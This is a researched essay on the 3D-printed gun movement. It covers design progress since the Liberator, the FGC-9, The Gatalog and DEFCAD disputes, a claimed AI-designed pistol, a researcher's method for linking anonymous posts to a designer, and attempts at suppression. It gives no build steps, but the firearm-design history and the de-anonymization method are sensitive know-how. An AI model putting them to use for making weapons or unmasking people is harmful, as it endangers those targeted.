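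Some remixes change what a gun can do. After the Urutau's release, someone adapted it to take a more popular type of magazine, which ZC had declined to do. Counting files doesn't distinguish a change like that from a new grip pattern.

New designs took much longer. Almost seven years passed between the Liberator in May 2013 and the FGC-9 in March 2020, and more than three between the Mk II and the Urutau. Derwood's guns and the rifling method both date from the first gap, but the FGC-9 was the first reliable gun that needed no regulated parts. This pace is slow for a field with a reputation for constant innovation, though it may be fast for unpaid people working in their spare time on something that can injure them.

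Better printers may also explain some of the progress. A printer cost about £700 in 2013, according to The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it*, and an entry-level model later cost a quarter of that. Stronger plastics also became easy to buy. Dent and colleagues found good machines on sale for less than $200 in 2023. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) attributes the advance of consumer printing to expired patents and a large worldwide community of designers and hobbyists. Gun designers benefited from that community's work, though most of its members presumably had no interest in guns.

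Whether a 3D-printed gun works at all can depend on the printer. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers made Liberators on an unsuitable type of printer. Parts began to break during assembly, and none of the guns could fire. If an unsuitable printer can ruin a gun, part of the improvement since 2013 must be due to better printers.

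But better printers can't explain all of the improvement. If they were the main cause, fully printed guns should have gained the most, since they rely most on printed plastic. In the Schaufelbühl catalogue, however, postings of fully printed guns rose for the last time in 2020 and then fell steeply, while postings of hybrids kept increasing. The catalogue attributes the fall mainly to the poor performance of fully printed guns. Designers seem to have moved away from these guns while plastic printing was getting better and cheaper, though the dates are rough because they record when a file appeared on a site, not when its designer first released it.

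Cheap printers probably greatly increased the number of people who could attempt a gun and made the printed parts of any design more dependable. The designers' own contribution is easiest to see in the instructions and in the reduced need for regulated parts, including those on the European list of essential components, because better printers affect neither.

### Which designs people took up

A design that nobody builds adds little to what novices do. A 2024 study by Schaufelbühl and colleagues gives some idea of which types people built. The researchers collected 186 cases from 2014 to August 2023 in which police, journalists or others had reported printed guns or gun parts, usually after a seizure. Parts-kit guns appeared in 87 cases, hybrids in 64 and fully printed guns in only 14. Some cases involved more than one type, and others involved only parts or items that the researchers could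 not identify.

The FGC-9 accounts for 46 of the 64 hybrid cases, although the earlier catalogue had counted about 170 different hybrids. Hybrids made up only about 15 per cent of the catalogue's entries but appeared in roughly a third of the cases. Parts-kit guns were much more common in the catalogue than in the cases. Publishing many variants of a gun evidently doesn't mean that many people will build it.

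Law probably explains much of the pattern. Most of the parts-kit guns turned up in the United States, and hybrids made up most of the printed guns in Europe and Oceania.

These figures are not a reliable measure of how many printed guns exist. They come largely from media and police reports in a handful of languages, and many cases never become public, according to the paper. The FGC-9 may also be over-represented because an officer or reporter is more likely to recognize a famous design than an obscure hybrid. But recognition alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead, or the near absence of fully printed guns, since the Liberator is famous too.

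### A pistol presented as AI-designed

In October 2026 Cody Wilson announced a pistol called the WASP, which he described as "the first AI-made gun". According to Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*, which relays a report by The Verge, the design came from an AI model that Wilson calls GatGPT. He also claimed to have made "an AI that can generate guns". The Verge reported that the model was trained on DEFCAD's library of gun files.

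The Verge described the gun as "little more than a pistol barrel attached to a spring-loaded plastic box" and thought it closely resembled the Liberator, which also fires a single shot. Judged by what a novice could do with it, the gun is a step back from the FGC-9, and it may also need a factory-made barrel.

Wilson presented one pistol, and the published picture of it came from Defense Distributed. That is some evidence that a model can contribute to a gun design, but one example isn't enough to show that it can generate guns in general. Wilson would have to show it producing several different working guns and say how much a person had corrected each one. Outside testers could settle the separate question of the WASP's reliability fairly easily by firing it. Wilson also stands to gain from claiming a "first", as he did in 2013.

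How the model learned may complicate the old argument about credit. Derwood's admirers can point to a particular gun as the source of the FGC-9. If a model has learned from a whole library of designs, its output has no single source, and the designers who filled the library may find it hard to show which of their ideas it used.

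## How decentralized the design groups are

The Urutau had a designer in Brazil and volunteer testers in the United States, but its release had to wait for one test manager at The Gatalog. People who call the design groups decentralized are probably thinking of the scattered volunteers, while a government looking for someone to sue will be more interested in the manager.

How decentralized a group is depends on who designs the guns, who hosts the files, who decides what the group releases, and who holds the money and legal rights. A single group can be much more decentralized in some of these respects than in others.

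### Designers and users

Deterrence Dispensed looked most decentralized in its membership. Members worked together without knowing one another's names or locations, so an arrested member could not have given police a full list of the others. But leading figures sometimes learned one another's identities. Matthew Larosiere, a Florida lawyer who designs guns under the name Fuddbusters, told Christensen (2025), a reporter for the news site Florida Bulldog, that he had once known another designer's identity but had forgotten it.

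The group's online community also grew quickly, from almost 1,000 users in August 2019, according to Basra, to over 18,000 by October 2023. This doesn't mean that the number of designers grew as fast, because anyone could open an account, including hobbyists with questions, researchers and police officers. If Ivan the Troll's 2019 figure of 100 active developers was right and had not changed, developers would have made up about one in 180 users by October 2023, but nobody outside the group knows the real share.

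The credits on published designs are better evidence. California sued The Gatalog's leading figures in February 2026. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the group's catalogue has more than 150 gun and accessory designs, including more than 20 by John Elik, whom it identifies as Ivan the Troll, six by Alexander Holladay and two by Larosiere. These three are the officers of The Gatalog's foundation, so its leaders account for only about a fifth of the designs. California had no reason to understate their share, since it wants to hold them responsible for the whole catalogue.

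The credits overlap, though, and all three officers have some connection with one gun. In a copyright suit of his own, Larosiere claims at least seven designs. One is a version of a printable rifle receiver that researchers credit to Ivan the Troll, and Holladay has designed a stronger part for the same gun, according to CTRLPEW LLC's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which Holladay and his company filed in Florida.

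In the wider community, too, a few people do much of the design work, though anyone with the skill can contribute. The two most prolific designers in the Schaufelbühl catalogue account for about a quarter of its entries, mostly with remixes.

### Where the files are

The Gatalog's website holds no gun files. The California Attorney General describes a home page with ten links, each to a profile on an outside video- and file-sharing platform where visitors can download the designs for free. Holladay's company, CTRLPEW, runs another website that describes the designs and links to the same profiles. If the platform removed those profiles, the download links on both sites would stop working.

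That dependence is risky. Veilleux-Lepage called the platform "largely defunct" when he wrote about the Urutau in January 2025, but it was still working a year later, when an analyst for California downloaded everything on the profiles.

DEFCAD more obviously depends on a single organization. Defense Distributed runs the site, so a court order against the company can take the whole collection offline, as happened for long periods after 2018.

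The files are more likely to survive than either hub because copies exist in many places. Larosiere made this point when Defense Distributed blamed The Gatalog for the printed pistol that prosecutors say killed the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. He told Christensen that nobody knew where the killer had downloaded the design, which was "also posted on [Wilson's] website". Larosiere was defending himself, but the duplicates in the Schaufelbühl catalogue support his point. Each camp keeps copies of designs that the other could lose, even though the two dislike each other intensely.

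### Who approves a release

The Gatalog is much more centralized in its releases. The California Attorney General quotes the group's documentation, which requires approval by "Gatalog leadership" before a file can appear on the profiles. Users can share and test unfinished work in a beta programme. The group then distributes one final version, which must include thorough instructions and models that third parties have verified. Its stated reason is that a stranger who finds the files years later should be able to build the gun.

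No court has tested the complaint's allegations. This part is stronger than most because it relies on the group's own written rules, though the rules alone don't show how strictly the group applies them. The group did apply them to the Urutau, which it didn't release until the test manager had reviewed it. The gun's automatic fire never met The Gatalog's testing standard.

The manual's writer also had a kind of veto. He refused to describe automatic fire because he feared export law, though his refusal was only one of ZC's three reasons for dropping it. A company could have given the chapter to another employee, but a volunteer project has to find someone else who is willing.

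Designers need the leadership's approval only to publish in The Gatalog's own catalogue. The Urutau, for example, was already public when the group released its own edition. A designer who doesn't want to wait can publish alone, without The Gatalog's logo and perhaps with a smaller audience.

The leadership's approval matters more for a novice. According to the California Attorney General, the CTRLPEW website says that Gatalog releases are the only ones it will cover "in any detail". Someone who learns to print guns from its guides will therefore mostly encounter designs that the leaders have approved, even though the leaders cannot forbid others.

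FOSSCAD seems to have had no comparable review, and there is no sign that anyone could stop a member from publishing an untested design. The later groups probably accepted some central control because it made their guns better.

### The foundation and the money

A lawsuit about a name and a logo revealed that The Gatalog had a formal organization behind it. According to *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (Basra, 2024), one designer had named a printable ammunition magazine after Everytown for Gun Safety, an American gun-control group, and another had put Everytown's logo on a design. Everytown sued both designers, as well as The Gatalog and DEFCAD. Basra describes the claim as copyright infringement, although names and logos more often fall under trademark law.

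The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, paid the defendants' lawyer at first, and DEFCAD later took over the cost, so the rival camps shared a defence for a time. They eventually settled and agreed to remove the disputed files from both hubs.

The court files showed that The Gatalog was associated with Gatalog Foundation Inc., a Florida nonprofit with three directors or officers and a registered purpose of "outreach and education". Basra concluded that the developers worked together more formally than outsiders understood, and that the leadership appeared closely coordinated. He noted that two of the foundation's three directors or officers held similar positions at other firearms businesses.

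The California Attorney General names Larosiere as the foundation's president, Holladay as treasurer and Elik as director. The Attorney General also says that the foundation existed from 2019 to 2021 as Deterrence Dispensed, an unincorporated association, which would make it the old design group with a new name and a legal form.

Larosiere disagrees. He told Christensen that the Gatalog "doesn't really exist" and is "just a name" that people online who like guns had grouped themselves around. He said that he had founded the nonprofit to publish a magazine but had not yet done so, and that the nonprofit had $5 in the bank. He also said that the website belonged to Holladay and had no way of making money.

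Everyone in this argument has a legal interest in whether The Gatalog is an organization. California needs defendants whom a court can order to stop. Defense Distributed, which accused The Gatalog of being a "criminal racketeering enterprise" in December 2024, competes with it and was already fighting Larosiere in court. Larosiere is legally safer if there is no organization to sue. The rules requiring The Gatalog's leadership to approve files count against his claim that it is only a name, but he may well be right that the foundation itself does very little.

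The California Attorney General alleges that the CTRLPEW website sells merchandise, earns commissions on printing equipment and collects donations for designers, with a separate donation page for each of the three officers. Larosiere and Holladay also operate MAF Corp., a company that sells parts kits for finishing the printed guns, and many of the manuals recommend it. Christensen found both men listed as partners in the business in Florida corporate records. Someone who downloads a free frame may therefore buy the rest of the gun from them. Neither account gives sales figures, so it is unclear whether the income provides a good living or only helps cover costs.

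Some money bypasses these companies altogether. The Urutau's manual, for example, asked readers to donate cryptocurrency to support further development, as Veilleux-Lepage reports.

The table applies the four questions to each group. The evidence for FOSSCAD and Are We Cool Yet? is thin, and where the table lists no company for a group, that may only mean that no lawsuit has revealed one.

| Group | Who designs | Who hosts the files | Who decides on releases | Who holds the money and rights |
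|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSSCAD | Pseudonymous members | Outside hosting services | Apparently each designer | No known company |
| Deterrence Dispensed | Pseudonymous members in several countries | Outside platforms | The group had a review process, but its starting date is unclear | No company before 2021, according to California |
| Are We Cool Yet? | Pseudonymous members, who also test other people's guns | Unclear | Unclear, though the group objects to unauthorized use of its logo | Unclear |
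| The Gatalog | Many designers; the three officers account for about a fifth of the designs | One outside platform | Its leadership, after testing | Mainly the officers' companies and individual designers |
| DEFCAD | Many designers, some of whom object to being there | Defense Distributed | Defense Distributed | Defense Distributed collects the fees; the rights are in dispute |

### Free to download or free to copy

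The Gatalog and DEFCAD each accuse the other of betraying openness, but they mean different things by it. Basra reports that The Gatalog charges its users nothing. DEFCAD admits only US citizens and residents who pay a membership fee, which started at $60 a year in 2024, but its files carry an open licence that lets anyone modify and repost them. Larosiere has registered copyrights in designs that people can download for free. The Gatalog is therefore more open to foreigners living abroad who want files, but an American who wants to publish a remix may prefer DEFCAD's licence, provided that DEFCAD had the right to grant it.

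The Gatalog's supporters argue that Wilson makes money from other people's unpaid work. In January 2024, Ivan the Troll publicly accused DEFCAD of stealing as much of that work as possible. He and others also say the site collects too much personal information and has had a data breach. Wilson denies both claims.

Wilson's side replies that DEFCAD is lawful because of its restrictions. According to Christensen, Defense Distributed told the court that it was the only firm "serious enough to do the work legally" and accused The Gatalog of breaking export rules. The company had spent years fighting the government over this issue, so it had reason to be careful about who could download its files. Its membership fee is harder to justify on legal grounds, since checking a user's residence doesn't require $60 a year.

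Wilson also says that his rivals are the ones who want to make money. He alleges that one of the foundation's directors copyrighted several build documents and that another demanded payment before DEFCAD could share the FGC-9 files. As evidence, he posted a screenshot of a $2,500 payment to a director's company. If the screenshot is genuine, it shows that somebody paid the company, but the explanation of what the payment was for comes largely from Wilson.

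He has a better point about consistency. Deterrence Dispensed once used the motto "Code is free speech. Copyright is theft." Larosiere, the president of its successor, now sues people for copyright infringement. He can answer that he gives his work away and objects only when someone else sells it. But a copyright owner who allows free copying can generally refuse permission for new copies later, and Deterrence Dispensed rejected that power in its motto, whether or not anyone used it.

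### Larosiere against Wilson

Larosiere sued Wilson, DEFCAD and Defense Distributed in federal court in Orlando on 6 September 2024. According to 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printed Gunfight*, he accuses them of posting his files, photographs and written guides without permission and charging for access. He also objects to DEFCAD pages that look like his and Elik's own profiles, because they suggest that the designers uploaded the files themselves. Wilson says the site works partly as an encyclopedia and would list a file under its creator's name in any case.

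The central legal question is whether anyone can own the design file of a gun part. US copyright law protects creative works but generally not "useful articles", or objects with a practical function. Wilson argues that every design decision in these files serves the gun's function, so they contain nothing creative to protect. He thinks Larosiere should have sought design patents but lost the chance by giving away most of his work.

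Larosiere answers that a useful article has to be a physical object. His files are models and technical drawings, which the copyright statute lists among protected works. He also cites a court decision that excluded technical drawings from the definition of useful articles. He told 3D Printing Industry that his complaint is "always 'stop selling my drawing,'" and he says he does not want to stop people from printing guns.

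His argument is stronger for an ordinary drawing, which an engineer has to read before making anything. A printable gun file is a drawing too, but much of its value is that it takes little work to turn into the object. Michael Weinberg, an open-source hardware advocate whom the magazine consulted, thought extending copyright to such files was bad policy. He warned that it could become a "back door way" to protect functional objects that copyright is not meant to cover. The Copyright Office had registered the designs as models, and Weinberg thought it unclear what that meant for people who wanted to use them as working parts.

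Both camps have other reasons to describe the files as they do. In the Florida suit against California's officials, CTRLPEW LLC calls Holladay's models "digital sculptures", which helps a free-speech claim and also fits Larosiere's copyright argument. Wilson now stresses how functional the files are, but he spent years defending his own as speech. The two positions are compatible, because the law can protect something as speech without giving anyone a copyright in it.

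A victory for Larosiere would also affect people who have never paid DEFCAD. Copyright owners control derivative works, so a designer could object to a remix, and Larosiere complains that DEFCAD told its users they could make and distribute changed versions. One person would then hold the rights to a popular design, even if many volunteers had tested it. Larosiere does not expect such disruption and calls the law settled.

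The outcome of the suit is unclear. While it was pending, the defendants agreed to remove the disputed photographs and text but continued to contest the claim over the models. Justia's court listing *Defense Distributed, et al v. John Elik, et al* (2026) shows a copyright appeal involving Larosiere, Defense Distributed, Elik and Holladay, filed on 27 April 2026, but not which decision was appealed. One of Defense Distributed's lawyers is listed as a party, so the appeal may concern something other than who owns the designs.

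### What could survive a loss

Published designs could survive the loss of any one member or organization. JStark1809, a designer of the FGC-9, died in 2021, and people have continued to build and modify the gun. Losing a hosting site would be slightly more disruptive. The files would survive if somebody kept copies, but users might have to search for a new site and would find it harder to tell a tested file from a bad one.

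Groups can also keep producing new designs without a particular person. In October 2024 federal agents arrested a man whom Defense Distributed describes as one of The Gatalog's principals. The California Attorney General counted more than 200 files on the group's profiles in June 2024 and more than 240 in January 2026. These counts don't show how many files appeared after the arrest or whether they were any good, but the catalogue evidently did not depend on him.

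An individual project is more fragile. The Urutau recovered from its stalled first round of testing because ZC could take it to The Gatalog. Without that group, he would have had to recruit new testers one by one. Unpublished work is even more vulnerable, since there may be only one copy. Holladay stopped publishing after California sued him. CTRLPEW LLC says in a filing that his stronger rifle part is finished but unreleased, and that a Florida man whose printed rifle has broken three times is waiting for it. The plaintiffs want to show that California has harmed them, so they have reason to present the part as irreplaceable. Another designer could presumably draw a similar part, but would have to start without Holladay's file.

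Testing and approval would have to change if The Gatalog closed. Experienced volunteers could set up a new review process, as they have before, but beginners would have no quick way to tell whether to trust it. The CTRLPEW website depends even more on one man. When Holladay stopped publishing new work, so did the site. The existing files stayed available, but readers lost the service they had relied on to find and explain new designs.

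The money and legal rights would be hardest for other members to take over. They could open a new donation page, but they would not receive the income from Holladay's website or the parts business, and only the owner of a valid copyright can license it. Losing the Gatalog Foundation might matter least because, if Larosiere's account is accurate, the movement would lose only a name and $5 if a court dissolved it.

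## Anonymous and pseudonymous designers

In the design groups, a volunteer who takes over an unfinished gun or sets up a new review process has to win the trust of strangers who usually know the volunteer only by a pseudonym.

Anonymous writers have no lasting identity, so readers can't tell whether two messages came from the same person. Pseudonymous writers keep using one name that isn't their legal name, so readers can connect this year's work with last year's even if they never learn who wrote it.

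The message board 4chan allows both anonymous and pseudonymous posting. It labels writers "Anonymous" by default and gives each an ID that lasts for only one discussion. Users who want recognition can choose a name and add a password-protected code, which shows that the same person is writing each time. Basra found that JStark1809, who led the design of the FGC-9, used the site both ways. On its weapons board he posted under his usual name, sometimes with the code, which distinguished him from impostors who were also posting as JStark1809. On its politics board he posted as "Anonymous".

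### Why design groups need lasting names

A drawing doesn't show whether a gun will injure the person who fires it, but someone who downloads the file can ask who designed it, whether that designer's earlier guns worked and who tested this one. The answers are useful only if people keep using the same names. If every file came from "Anonymous", neither careful testing nor publishing a dangerous gun would affect a designer's reputation.

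A reputation built this way can matter outside the groups too. Hays and colleagues, for example, credit "Ivan T." as a co-author without giving his legal name. Some pseudonyms don't conceal the person's identity. Larosiere's real name is public, so his alias, Fuddbusters, works more like a brand.

Other designers have stronger reasons to hide. Der Spiegel's *The Shadowy, Homemade Weapons Community Just Keeps on Growing* (Baumgärtner, Epp and colleagues, 2021) reports that unlicensed gunmaking in Germany carries up to ten years in prison. JStark1809 told the magazine that meeting a reporter in person would be "extremely risky". Ivan the Troll, an American, was more worried about employers and harassment. He told Grey Dynamics in an interview, *The Ghost Gun*, that he was sure the government could identify him "at the drop of a hat" if it wanted to.

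Designers who hide their identities can also harm other people. During the Everytown copyright case, one designer seemed to hint on Reddit that he had given his lawyer a random person's address as his own. Basra reports that other hobbyists criticized him for possibly implicating a stranger. His standing in the community could suffer even though nobody there needed to know his legal name.

Concealment also helped JStark1809 with publicity. He wore a mask and sunglasses on camera, and a November 2020 documentary made him the face of the movement. Viewers knew his gun and his slogans but very little about him, and one member of Deterrence Dispensed thought the mask let them "kind of put themselves in his shoes".

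### How Basra linked the anonymous posts

In October 2021, Der Spiegel identified JStark1809 as "Jacob D.", a 28-year-old German. Two years later, Basra published Jacob D.'s original surname, Duygu, and attributed hundreds of anonymous 4chan comments to him.

Basra started with the Twitter account to which Wilson had replied "fix it". A web search for the account's name turned up a May 2017 discussion on 4chan's politics board, in which an "Anonymous" writer invited a stranger to contact him at that account. Nine more comments in the discussion had the same temporary ID, so they came from the same writer. An impostor could have written the comments, but few people had reason to impersonate an unknown German two years before anyone had heard of JStark1809.

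Basra compared these ten comments with 230 from Duygu's named accounts on the weapons board, Reddit and Twitter. He recovered some of the older comments from the Wayback Machine and a site that retrieves deleted Reddit posts. He found that Duygu almost always wrote "i" in lower case unless it began a sentence, and usually put a space before question marks and exclamation marks.

Basra then searched 4plebs, a volunteer archive of the politics board, for more comments by the same writer. He considered only users whom 4chan had marked with a German flag. Some searches used words from the first discussion, such as "Hannover", Duygu's home city. Others used images, because the archive gives each one a digital fingerprint and can list every time it was posted. Basra required at least two of four kinds of evidence to attribute a set of comments to Duygu.

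| Evidence | What Basra looked for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing habits | The lower-case "i" and the extra spaces | Other Germans may share them, and Basra doesn't estimate how many do |
| Statements about himself | For example, that he was Kurdish or a soldier | Easy to invent |
| Recurring topics | For example, the Syrian civil war, guns and moving to the United States | Many people on the board discussed them |
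| Repeated images | The same picture, especially a rare one with the same filename | Other users can copy pictures |

With this method, Basra identified 719 comments in 89 discussions between March 2017 and June 2021, about two thirds of them from 2017. He says he can attribute them to Duygu with at least 95 per cent confidence, and he discarded comments he considered only likely or highly likely to be Duygu's.

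The 95 per cent is Basra's own judgement. He doesn't describe testing the method on writers whose identities he already knew, which could have shown how often it picks the wrong person. The writing habits aren't independent evidence for the result either, since he used them to select the comments.

The images are much better evidence. One photograph of a soldier, with his head cropped out, appeared in 16 discussions in 2017, 2018 and 2021. 4chan gives a picture a new filename when someone downloads it, but this one kept appearing under the same two ordinary names, which suggests one person was posting it from his own computer. Basra also found an uncropped photograph showing the man's face. A face-search engine matched it to a music profile in the name of Jakob Duygu, and a travel profile in that name mentioned Hannover and plans to join the German army.

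The images also showed that the writer had lied in a 2021 discussion, where he posted the cropped photograph and said that his parents came from Armenia and Iran. He had earlier described them as Kurds from Turkey.

The evidence is thinner for some other comments. Basra's published list shows no writing habits, personal statements or images for one set of three comments from September 2017, though the list is simplified and leaves out topics and some pictures. He accepts that he may have attributed a few comments to the wrong person. The identification of Duygu and the general pattern of his comments are strong, but any single quotation is less certain.

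### What he said in public and in private

As JStark1809, Duygu spoke about universal rights. He said that guns would have helped the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China, and cited the Holocaust as an argument against disarming citizens. In the 2020 documentary he said of his group, "we do not like racists. We do not like xenophobes." The same year, he told Der Spiegel that the group expelled openly racist people.

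His anonymous comments would presumably have got him expelled. He used racist and antisemitic slurs, praised Hitler and wrote of exterminating Islam. He verbally abused refugees, though he was the son of Kurdish refugees himself. He described himself as an incel, a man who wants a sexual relationship but can't find one, and his comments about women were often hateful. In 2017 he threatened to shoot political opponents, whom he called "traitors".

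He still held these views after the documentary came out. In January 2021, about two months after its release, he complained anonymously that Germany had no right-wing counterpart to the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group of the 1970s. He wanted someone to kill politicians and police officers.

Basra thinks Duygu's comments were sincere, because they were consistent over several years and Duygu posted photographs from his own life to prove he was genuine. Even so, Duygu may not have meant all of them. Basra cites a study of 8.2 million posts on the politics board which found hateful terms in 12 per cent of them, and users there often exaggerate to provoke a reaction. A friend who had known Duygu online and offline told Basra that he had an "exceptionally strong moral compass" and no wish to hurt anyone. Basra found no indication that Duygu tried to carry out his threats. The comments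 are good evidence of his beliefs, but they are much less reliable as a guide to what he would have done.

Duygu said openly that he didn't care if a criminal built an FGC-9, since someone else might use one to liberate his town. When an anonymous user asked in 2021 what he had done for the right-wing cause, he answered that he had "contributed big league". Basra thinks that he was probably referring to the gun, and that he hoped right-wing or anti-government groups in Germany would use it. That hope would be compatible with his public position, because a gun available to everyone would also be available to those groups.

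### The raid and his death

The police found Duygu without using his anonymous comments. According to Baumgärtner and colleagues, a British financial services company had passed on information about him, which reached German investigators in December 2020. After months of work, officers raided his flat in late June 2021. They found a 3D printer, phones, a laptop and hard drives, but no weapons. He remained free.

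Der Spiegel reported that relatives found him dead two days after the raid. Basra counts the two days from his release after questioning, which may have been the same day as the raid.

Coroners ruled out foul play and believed that he had died naturally, but after an autopsy the official cause of death remained "undetermined". He had apparently had a weak heart since birth, and one investigator suggested that the excitement had been too much for him. A tribute in the gun magazine Recoil calls the heart condition "previously unknown" and gives stress as the likely cause. Basra considers suicide possible but doesn't claim to have established it. Stress and a weak heart are a plausible but unproven explanation.

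Investigators feared that supporters would treat Duygu as a martyr, and many did. In 2023 a fellow designer said Duygu had gone "from the friendly guy" in a chat room to "an ethereal martyr". His admirers had little else to judge him by until Basra published the anonymous comments that October.

### The naming of "Ivan the Troll"

Ivan the Troll became the movement's best-known spokesman after Duygu's death. In September 2024 The New York Times identified him as John Elik, a 26-year-old licensed gun manufacturer from Illinois.

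A lawsuit had named Elik as an owner of a website that promoted printed guns, and Basra and the security researcher Nathan Mayer were the first to link him to Ivan's accounts, partly by comparing photographs. Basra did not print the name in his article. The newspaper repeated their work and added to it, using court documents, company records and Elik's social media accounts.

Its reporters also wrote to Elik's email address and got a reply from an Ivan the Troll account. The writer declined to answer questions because he didn't expect fair treatment. He complained that the newspaper was focusing on "European cops complaining about a small number of guns" instead of the FGC-9's use "as a tool of liberation", presumably by the insurgents in Myanmar. The newspaper doesn't report that he denied being Elik. California has since named Elik in its lawsuit.

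In *Article Exposing Gun-Printing 'Menace' Fails to Note Him Doing Anything Illegal* (2024), the gun-rights site Bearing Arms objected to the exposure. The New York Times had found no indication that Elik was breaking the Illinois law on homemade gun parts. The case for naming him rested on his influence. He had helped design a gun that the newspaper traced to terrorists, drug dealers and insurgents in at least 15 countries, and he was its most prominent promoter. But he had told Grey Dynamics that he used an alias partly because someone would otherwise write a "hit piece" that employers could find, and the newspaper removed that protection by naming him.

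### What the members believe

Duygu's politics are a poor guide to those of other members, many of whom seem to take part as a hobby. *3D Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (Reason, 2026) describes the community as "dominated by hobbyists" who love the craft. Holladay told the magazine that some specialize in copying guns from science-fiction video games. Reason is sympathetic to gun owners, but Courtney Nilan, who heads the New York police unit for homemade guns, gave Rolling Stone a similar account. She said that the vast majority of the community had no intention of using their guns and that the people designing and testing them were "not committing any crimes".

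Nilan spoke to Jack Crosbie for the June 2026 profile *This Man Wants to Help You Print Your Own Gun*, which is about a designer who goes by Yeezy. Yeezy calls himself a "far left trantifa extremist", a joking mixture of "trans" and "antifa". He isn't transgender, but he has taught about 20 people, mostly trans women, to shoot, and explained the basics of printing guns to them. He thinks that if the government tries to stop some groups from buying guns, those groups should be able to make their own.

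Yeezy also sells shirts with slogans about shooting police officers and immigration agents, though he told Crosbie that the idea of killing anything "doesn't bring me joy". He hides his name because of threats from "the brunch liberals" and from right-wing parts of the gun industry. Another Bearing Arms article, *The Most Surprising Details of Rolling Stone's Deep Dive Into 3D-Printed Guns* (2026), suggests that the magazine would have been less friendly to a man in a Make America Great Again hat.

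One designer's politics can't show how common left-wing views are in the movement. CBS News also counts far-left, far-right and anarchist supporters, and found little that united them beyond wanting complete freedom to make guns. That position is broadly libertarian, though some who hold it would reject the label.

Deterrence Dispensed has tried to keep other politics out. Baumgärtner and colleagues found few political remarks in its chats, and members who made them received warnings such as "Guys no politics ples". A leading member later said that the group had to stay apolitical because its propaganda affected its reputation. In 2021 a member of another design group accused Duygu and Ivan the Troll of belonging to a European white nationalist movement, but offered no evidence. Ivan denied it and said that many of his group's administrators came from American minorities.

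The ban probably discourages open racism, but administrators can act only on what people say. *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (Rueben Dass, CSOH, 2025) reports that the Swedish white nationalist arrested in 2021 avoided removal by hiding his views in the chat rooms. Some members may also have been careless. Basra found that the group's test manager had given advice on getting started to a Twitter user whose profile picture was a Nazi flag.

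Dass counts at least 36 cases that link printed guns to the far right, 24 of them involving people acting alone. About 41 per cent concerned making a gun or trying to. The count shows that the guns attract violent extremists, but it is weak evidence about the designers. Someone can download a file without joining a group, and nobody knows how many people have done so. The Myanmar insurgents, who also use the FGC-9, have very different aims from the far right.

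Extremists sometimes try to join the community. GNET (2025) describes American extremists who print guns, hold an absolutist reading of the Second Amendment, and believe they must resist an "anti-white" left. Many ordinary members read the Second Amendment the same way, so an administrator may not notice anything unusual until the extremists bring up race.

Even the designers who exclude extremists from their chats don't try to keep guns from them. In October 2019 a right-wing extremist attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle, failed to get in, and killed two people nearby. His several homemade guns, one with printed parts, jammed repeatedly. Der Spiegel reports that he had watched a tutorial by Duygu and his associates, though Duygu said nobody in the community really knew the attacker. Duygu told the magazine he would rather let "even criminals and crooks" have guns than restrict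 them for everybody. Ivan admitted his comment might sound bad, but said that if the attacker had coordinated with them, "his guns might actually have worked halfway decently".

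## What suppression was tried, and what design work did afterwards

The designers refuse to choose who gets their files, so anyone who wants to keep printable guns from extremists has to act against the files, the sites that host them or the people who design them. Governments, companies and litigants have tried all three since 2013. New designs kept appearing, but whether suppression failed depends on what it was supposed to achieve.

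### Three possible effects

Suppression might make files harder to get, stop designs from improving, or reduce the number of people who make guns. One of these can happen without the others. A court order that takes a hub offline makes files harder to get that day, but a designer with his own copies can keep working. A ban on a chat room might end a project while every finished file stays easy to find. And more people may print guns each year because printers get cheaper, even if no one improves a design.

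Counts of recovered guns don't show whether any design got better. The California Attorney General reports that police in the state recovered 26 homemade guns without serial numbers in 2015, and an average of more than 11,000 such guns and conversion devices a year from 2021 to 2025. These totals include guns made from kits. San Francisco's police recovered only about 40 guns with printed parts from 2022 to 2025.

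The relevant effect of suppression is on improvement, meaning whether new designs worked better, were easier for a novice to make, or needed fewer regulated parts. The number of new files is a poor guide to improvement because so many are copies or cosmetic remixes. The dates of the important guns and designers' accounts of work they changed, delayed or abandoned are more useful.

### The original publisher goes offline, 2013 and 2018

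The State Department's letter of May 2013 went only to Defense Distributed, and the publishing of gun designs barely paused. Other people were altering the Liberator within a week, and a FOSSCAD user had posted files for a semi-automatic gun by September.

Improvement is harder to see in those first months. It is unknown whether the September design worked, and the first of Derwood's Shuty guns came out only in 2015. The takedown may have caused the two-year gap, or hobbyists may just have needed that long to get from a single-shot plastic pistol to something much more difficult. No earlier period of printed-gun design exists for comparison. Printers were also getting cheaper, and the Liberator had given the hobby worldwide publicity.

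The court orders of 2018 did more damage to the same organization. DEFCAD was offline for long periods, and Wilson's unrelated arrest added to the disruption. In his study of JStark1809, Basra describes supporters left uncertain and a new group, Deterrence Dispensed, forming to fill the gap. This is an example of displacement, in which suppression moves the work to other people or places without ending it.

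Displacement can still hinder design work. JStark1809 found some of his first collaborators for the new group by leaving messages on DEFCAD, the hub that the litigation was disrupting. A longer outage might have kept them from meeting. Derwood released no major successor to his April 2017 gun until May 2020. That gap includes the whole period of the 2018 orders, but it began more than a year before them, and an unpaid designer can take a break for many reasons.

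The new group, Deterrence Dispensed, announced the FGC-9 in March 2019, less than a year after the first court order. The states that had brought the case kept litigating, and the Washington State Attorney General later announced that Judge Richard Jones had granted a preliminary injunction against another attempt by the Trump administration to let gun files go online. The states were fighting a change in federal policy that Defense Distributed wanted to rely on. Blocking that change did little to restrain Deterrence Dispensed, which had never waited for federal permission.

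The longer-lasting effect was probably on access, since DEFCAD's owners say they restrict the site to US citizens and residents to stay within the law.

### Bans by companies, 2019 and 2021

In 2019 Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey pressed Twitter to ban Ivan the Troll. Twitter eventually did, and Ivan came back under another username. Basra reports that Ivan then designed a printable ammunition magazine and named it after the senator. Ivan said Menendez had pushed private companies to close his accounts, so he was attaching the senator's name to a magazine "that will exist as long as the internet does". A larger version holding 30 rounds soon followed.

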